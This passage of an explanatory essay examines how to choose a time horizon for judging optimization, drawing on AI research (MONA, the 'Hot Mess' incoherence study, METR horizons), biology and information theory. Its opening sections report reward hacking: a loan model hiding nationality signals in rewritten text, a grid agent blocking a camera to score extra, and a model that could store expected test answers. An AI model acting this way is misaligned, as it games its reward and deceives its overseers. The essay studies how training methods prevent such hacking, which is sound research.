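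In the second, the same model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and used this hidden signal to decide. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality barely affected its score. The researchers ran each method five times.

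The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent could obstruct the camera's view with one block and then score by pushing both in. The researchers varied the horizon and found that, with accurate approval, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour and longer horizons made hacking more likely. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it still performed well without hacking over a range of horizons.

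A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, and it won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They doubt that MONA could have found it, and they don't recommend the method for early 2025 systems. MONA would lose no performance if the overseer's approval matched the true long-run value of every action, but few overseers could judge actions that well.

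The overseer must also judge actions without seeing their results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made. The hidden signals returned, because later outcomes again affected the reward for the first step.

A shorter horizon isn't always safer or less effective. In one three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses one worth −91. A single step can also be long enough for a model to cheat within it. For instance, a model that writes a whole program in one step could store the expected answers in the program, and MONA would not prevent this.

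These experiments are good evidence that the selection horizon can determine which strategies a model learns, since the rewards were otherwise the same. They are weaker evidence about long horizons, because both language-model tasks had only two steps and the longer task was a toy grid. MONA removes only the incentive to set up later rewards, so, as with Carlsmith's coins, a model could still have a longer-term goal that training never penalized.

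### Whether models stay on course

A model might have a distant goal but fail to pursue it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

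For example, suppose a model writes a program 30 times and a test passes 27 times. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 0.1, of which bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09. The incoherence is 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. For a single test like this, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that rarely fails can have high incoherence.

One might expect errors to become more systematic over a long sequence. If every step adds a constant drift of 0.1 and random noise with a variance of 1, variance makes up 91% of the squared error after ten steps but only 9% after 1,000. The bias² from the drift grows with the square of the number of steps, while variance grows in proportion to the number of steps.

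Hägele and colleagues instead found that, in every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts per question.

Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. Longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily cause incoherence, and models may instead reason for longer on attempts where their reasoning has become confused.

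In the most direct test of optimization over time, researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The training data contained 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. When the models then continued from their own predictions, their incoherence rose as they took more steps. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

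Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged. If bias and variance start out equal, averaging four answers reduces incoherence from 50% to 20%. But an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again, so it would need to notice and correct its errors as it goes.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long, complex tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results support this for the tasks they tested, but they don't establish a maximum horizon for coherent optimization. The measure compares separate attempts, so a model that chose a different goal each time and pursued it steadily would score as highly incoherent. A consistent mistake may also come from a false belief rather than a wrong goal. The tasks had clear right answers,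 and Hägele and colleagues worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error will come to dominate as models improve. The commercial models they tested date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish them in minutes. This measure doesn't show how far ahead the model plans, how long its training episodes were, or whether its goals extend past the end of the task. A program that adjusts a pension fund every month for 40 years may pursue one target throughout and still fail all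 of METR's tasks.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. METR also scores each task only as a pass or a failure, and acknowledges that its method doesn't fully specify how much computing or other resources a model or person may use.

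METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon" to deal with these two problems. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would improve something by the same amount. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. Their curves cross like those of the two orchards, but the horizontal axis shows money instead of time.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated the human cost of each 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two regular contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work. It then let several AI models work on the problem, spending more than $10,000 in total. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. When METR retested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, neither had improved on the starting point, although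 both models had seemed to make progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

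## Ways to choose a horizon

A developer can look up how long a training episode lasts, but nobody has written down the period over which to judge a tree. An observer who has to choose the evaluation horizon T could take it from:

- the deadline in the system's goal
- the system's dynamics
- the period over which selection or design shaped the system
- the system's survival
- the observer's own purpose

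The observer could also decline to choose and report the results for every T.

### The deadline in the goal

Some goals include a deadline. If a baker has to deliver a wedding cake by noon on Saturday, an observer can score the bakery then. Richens and colleagues gave their agents formal goals in which each subgoal pairs some states to reach with a temporal operator, a symbol that specifies when to reach them, such as "at the next step" or "eventually".

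If a system only has to reach its goal eventually, an observer can record success when it happens but can never record failure, because the system might still succeed later. Goals of avoidance have the opposite problem. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that one can confirm a goal of reaching somewhere on first arrival, but can confirm "never enter the room" only when the period of observation ends. A watchman who has kept thieves out until 3 a.m. hasn't succeeded yet, and we can't tell when he has unless someone specifies when his shift ends.

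This rule also requires knowing the goal, and the same behaviour often fits several goals with different time spans, as it did for the planners who valued the treasure at 10 and at 100. *Robust Constraint* lists the time span a preference ordering covers as one of the free parameters in Yudkowsky's measure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a partial remedy. It scores how useful a goal is for predicting a system's behaviour, and can do this for a whole class of candidate goals. An observer could include deadlines in the candidates and compare "warm by six" with "warm by midnight", but a heater that always warms the house by five fits both.

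### Measuring how far a goal reaches

The biologist Michael Levin treats the reach of a system's goals as a measurable property. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) defines a system's cognitive boundary as the most distant events, in time and space, that the system can measure and tries to regulate. Levin plots time on one axis and space on the other, and calls the region inside the boundary a "cognitive light cone", after the diagrams physicists use in relativity.

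A tick has little memory or foresight and responds only to what is right beside it. A dog remembers a lot, but Levin thinks it can't be made to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People can plan decades ahead. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone working to stabilize world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond their lifespan. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) adds that the cone describes the size of a system's goals, not how far it can sense. For example, an astronomer can see a distant galaxy but can't try to move it.

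Levin applies the idea to cancer. Healthy cells take part in repairs that maintain a body for up to about 100 years, often far longer than the cells live. Cancer cells may kill their host, and themselves, within a year. He says a cell's time horizon shrinks when it loses electrical contact with its neighbours. He cites experiments in which changing the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles made pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer. In other experiments, the opposite change stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results support a role for electrical signals in cancer, but they don't measure how far ahead a cell's goals reach.

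Levin calls the diagram semi-quantitative and accepts that finding out a system's goals is hard. An observer could test longer and longer delays to find the longest at which a reward still changes what the system does, but the result would depend on the size of the reward. In the corridor with one snack, the planner with γ = 0.9 goes for a treasure worth 10 from up to 22 steps away, and for one worth 100 from up to 44. The observer must also choose a level, because a swarm, an animal in it and a cell in that animal can each have a different cone. The cone is closest to a planning horizon, so it determines T only for an observer who wants to judge a system by what it was trying to do.

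### The plateau between arrival and decay

*The ground of optimization* leaves the time horizon T unspecified. For a system with a long plateau, like the three-state chain, an observer can choose T by estimating how long the system takes to reach the plateau and how long it stays there, then picking a time between the two. One reasonable choice is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The chain arrives after about 10 steps and stays for about 10,000, so T would be about 316 steps.

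The rule fails if there is no gap between the two times. For example, a sculptor building a snowman during a thaw may lose the head before finishing the feet. Other systems have several plateaus, such as those that linger at one ghost attractor after another. Bagiński's complaint about convergence tests in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* also applies here, since someone has to decide how flat a plateau must be and for how long.

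Decay is also harder to define for living things. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that the constraints that maintain an organism act, decay and regenerate over distinct timescales. An oak replaces its leaves every year but may live for centuries. An observer who took a leaf's lifetime as the decay time would stop measuring far too early.

### The period that shaped the system

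An observer could set T to the period over which training or natural selection scored the system, because one would expect the system to do well over that period. Carlsmith's incentivized episode is one such period.

A philosophical approach called teleosemantics explains meaning in a similar way. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) illustrates it with a frog that snaps at small black spots. In the past, such spots tended to be flies, and frogs that caught flies did better, so on this view a black spot means "fly" to the frog today. By the same reasoning, one would judge the snap over the period in which it helped the frog's ancestors.

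Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't want their theory to depend on history. They find it unclear how teleosemantics would apply to non-living systems, primitive cells or organisms that people design. The difficulty is clearer if we suppose that colliding molecules happen to form an exact copy of the frog. The copy catches flies as well as the original does, but no process selected it, so this rule gives a horizon to the original but not to the copy.

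A difference in history is a poor reason to give two identical frogs different scores, although history may determine what a tongue is for, which would mean the copy's tongue isn't for anything. History is more useful as evidence of how long something will last. If an engineer has tested a type of valve for ten years, we have good reason to expect a new one to last ten years, and less reason to expect it to last twenty.

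### Survival after a time τ

Kolchinsky and Wolpert base their theory on what keeps a system in existence. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for this. In one version of their measure, the system and its environment start at time 0 and run until time τ. The researchers compare the actual case with a scrambled one, which breaks any initial correlation between the system and its surroundings. They then compare the system's viability in the two cases:

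V(τ) = the sum over all states x of p(x) × log2 p(x)

value of information = V(τ) in the actual case − V(τ) in the scrambled case

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. V is the negative of entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible states. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a bacterium can't reliably stay alive unless its entropy stays low.

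Swapping rocks between fields makes little difference to how many turn to dust within a year, so a rock's information has almost no value by this measure. The same is true of a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean, measured over an hour. But a bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to die within a year if it is moved to a random forest, so its information does have value.

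Kolchinsky and Wolpert also separate useful information from the rest. In a simple model, food lies in one of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which is log2 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. The agent can eat food that is one place away, so it needn't distinguish between the middle three places. Only 1.37 bits affect its viability at τ = 5 steps.

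The value of information can depend heavily on τ. Suppose 95% of birds that know where their food is survive each month, compared with 80% of birds that someone has moved. If we measure viability by the chance of being alive, an alternative that Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss, knowing where the food is adds 15 percentage points to viability after one month, 50 after nine months and 5 after five years, when nearly all the birds are dead.

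Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest two ways to choose τ. The first is for the researcher to pick a timescale that suits the system. For humans they suggest something between 100 milliseconds, roughly our fastest reaction time, and 100 years. The upper figure is about 30 billion times the lower, so this excludes very little. The second, more "objective" way is to choose the timescale that maximizes some measure of semantic information. For the birds this gives nine months. But they leave open which measure to maximize, and different measures can give different answers. The difference between the two survival rates peaks at nine months, while the ratio between them grows forever, from about 1.2 after one month to 4.7 after nine and 30,000 after five years. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) also notes that the result is "strictly dependent" on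 τ.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, use a system's expected lifetime as its viability, so they don't have to choose τ. Their simulated forager burns energy at a constant rate and heads for any food it detects. They measure its lifetime in multiples of how long a full store of energy would last without food, so the timescale comes from the forager itself.

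The researchers added errors to the forager's sense of direction and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 error levels. Its lifetime hardly changed until the errors were large enough to make it miss food it was heading for, and then fell sharply. A forager that can detect food from twice as far away as it can collect it starts to miss once errors can exceed 30 degrees. The pattern was the same for the mean lifetime, the median and other percentiles. But the mean is useful only if it is finite, and a forager that moves fast enough is effectively immortal because it gathers food faster than it uses it up.

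Survival is also a less neutral standard than it may appear. Sowinski and colleagues say that a system's own dynamics define its viability, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert say the scientist chooses the viability function. They point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low without remaining the same kind of thing. *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses possible experiments with synthetic cells and a flow reactor that could help show whether the theory works outside simulations.

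Many systems steer towards something other than their own survival. A guided missile uses information to destroy itself, so its information has negative value when measured by its effect on survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat negative value as a sign that a system is acting on its information wrongly. They argue that an agent with almost any goal that takes time must stay in existence to achieve it. This is true of a farmer, but a missile needs to exist only until it hits its target.

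### The purpose of the person asking

An observer can also choose T to suit the decision the measurement will inform. A tenant with one winter left in a flat should judge its thermostat over that winter. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which proposes a design for long-running AI agents, considers how often the person in charge checks on the agent. Someone who checks an agent once a day has good reason to measure what it can bring about in a day.

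The best support for this rule is the argument by Abel and colleagues that agency is relative to a frame. They start from a standard account in which agency requires four properties, and match each property to one of the four commitments in their frame. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, so picking out meaningful goals requires a further principle. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Since agency requires all four properties, it depends on the frame too. Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof for later work.

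*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) presents a formal theory of agents whose frame has two time horizons. One is the period over which an agent's choices can make a difference, and the other is used to test whether something is stable enough to count as an object. The paper denies that dependence on the frame is an arbitrary effect of the observer, and it compares systems only under matching frames.

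Something can be relative without being subjective. A passenger walking forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a velocity of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. *Wigner's Frame* (2025) makes the same distinction for an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which quantum states are relative to reference frames but "not subjective". Similarly, observers who agree on the state ordering, the reference distribution and T must also agree that the spender gained 3 bits by step 10.

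Rajcic and Søgaard's case against objective measures of goal-directedness seems to show only that goal-directedness is relative to a model. It still need not be a matter of opinion, because two observers can check how well a given model fits a system and get the same answer.

The comparison with velocity is imperfect. The train's speed is enough to convert one of the passenger's velocities into the other, but converting the spender's score at step 10 into its score at step 100 requires knowing what happened in between. Also, in physics, all steadily moving frames are equally valid, while some values of T are plainly worse than others, such as one second for a tree.

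Choosing T by purpose leaves room for abuse. A fertilizer company could decide that its purpose was to assess orchards at step 10. Announcing T and the reason for it before taking measurements would help, but the company could still choose a time when it expected to do well. The rule also can't be used to choose T if nobody has a decision to make, as with a tree on an uninhabited island.

### Reporting the whole curve

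People who choose different time horizons (T) can still agree on how to rank two systems if one leads throughout. To apply this rule, an observer states a range of T, plots both systems' scores, and ranks one above the other only if it is never behind in that range and is ahead at least once.

Suppose the saver overtakes the spender at step 30 and stays ahead until step 5,000. The saver then ranks higher at any horizon between those steps, so someone who cares about step 200 and someone who cares about step 2,000 will rank the two the same way.

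This rule gives no ranking in the cases where the choice of T matters most. Comparing how much of the range each system leads for can settle these cases only after a scale is chosen. If the curves cross at step 30, the spender leads for about 29% of the range from step 1 to step 100 on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts for as much as going from 10 to 100, it leads for about 74%.

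Much of the curve may also lie in the future. Nobody can plot the next 300 years of a newly planted tree, but older trees of the same species give a reasonable forecast.

### Circularity and the choice of clock

A rule for choosing a horizon, T, is circular if an observer needs to know T to apply it. Taking T from the goal's deadline is circular if the observer has to infer the goal from behaviour, because that inference usually assumes a horizon. It isn't circular if the goal comes from a contract or a computer program. The plateau rule requires a target but not a date. If an observer took the chain's decayed state as its target, the system would seem to arrive only after about 10,000 steps.

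A system's history can supply the horizon when someone has recorded the period, as with a training run. For evolution, an observer must first decide how many generations fitness should cover, which philosophers of biology still dispute. Choosing the τ that maximizes the value of information favors every system by measuring it at the timescale that suits it best. The result is still informative, because a rock scores low at any τ. An observer's purpose can also set the horizon, and it is independent of the result if the observer settles on it before measuring. Reporting the whole curve avoids choosing a single T but still requires a state ordering and a range of values for T.

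How time is measured matters too. Switching from minutes to seconds does not affect any of these rules if the observer converts every figure, though it would affect a rule such as "always measure at T = 100". *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* allows an agent's horizon to be a number of actions, a number of tokens or a length of ordinary time at a given rate of action. Switching between these measures is harder, because no fixed factor converts one into another if the agent's pace varies.

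Some rules for choosing a horizon depend less than others on which clock is used. A deadline usually comes with its own clock, as does a buyer's purpose. A date between arrival and decay stays between them on any clock, although the geometric mean of the two times may move. The median lifetime of a forager also marks the same moment on any clock, while the mean may not. A horizon based on history often leaves the choice of clock open, because the same period of selection could be counted as 20 generations or 100 years.

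Comparing whole curves works only if time is measured in the same unit for both systems. Suppose one program takes ten actions per second and reaches its target after 100 actions, while another takes one action per second and needs 50. The first program finishes in 10 seconds and the second in 50, although the first uses twice as many actions. Someone waiting for the answer would count seconds, while someone who pays for each action would count actions.

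### A thermostat, two orchards and a tree

Suppose a thermostat and its boiler take an hour to warm a house to 20 degrees and last for 15 years. A tree takes 80 years to reach full size, its target in Flint's account, and lives for 300. The orchards are the spender's and the saver's.

| Source of T | Thermostat | Spender and saver | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal's deadline | Optimizes, if the goal is 20 degrees at all times after the first hour | No verdict until someone sets a harvest date | No verdict, because nobody set a date |
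| Plateau | Optimizes, for T from an hour to several years | No ranking without a shared plateau | Optimizes, for T from 80 years to nearly 300 |
| Selection or design | Optimizes over the life its designers planned | Depends on when the builder tested the crops | Optimizes, if judged by descendants over one or more generations |
| Survival | Does not optimize | Neither optimizes | Optimizes |
| Observer's purpose | Optimizes, for a tenant with one winter left | Spender wins if the lease ends at step 10, saver if it ends at step 100 | Weak for shade next year, strong for timber in 80 years |
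| Whole curve | High from the first hour until it wears out | Spender leads at step 10, saver at step 100, level at step 10,000 | Slow rise, long plateau, then a fall |

For the thermostat, every rule except survival leads to much the same result. The range from an hour to 15 years is so wide that it includes almost any T a person would choose. The result under the survival rule differs because it doesn't depend on what the thermostat does for the house. If someone connected the thermostat to a sensor in a different house, the rooms might go cold, but the thermostat would last about as long as before.

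The tree counts as an optimizer under the plateau, selection, survival and whole-curve methods, though over different periods. The results agree because a tree usually has to stay alive to grow, and growing helps it reproduce. They would agree less for a bamboo that grows for decades, flowers once and dies. Its flowering would be a success under selection, which counts descendants, but a failure under survival.

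We can't use any of the rules to choose between the spender and the saver from their scores alone. We can choose using the goal's deadline or the observer's purpose, but only because a person supplies a date. These two rules agree if the same person programmed the robots and is judging them. But if the owner programmed both robots to produce as much fruit as possible at step 100, and a tenant has to leave at step 10, the saver has done better at its task while the spender has been more useful to the tenant.
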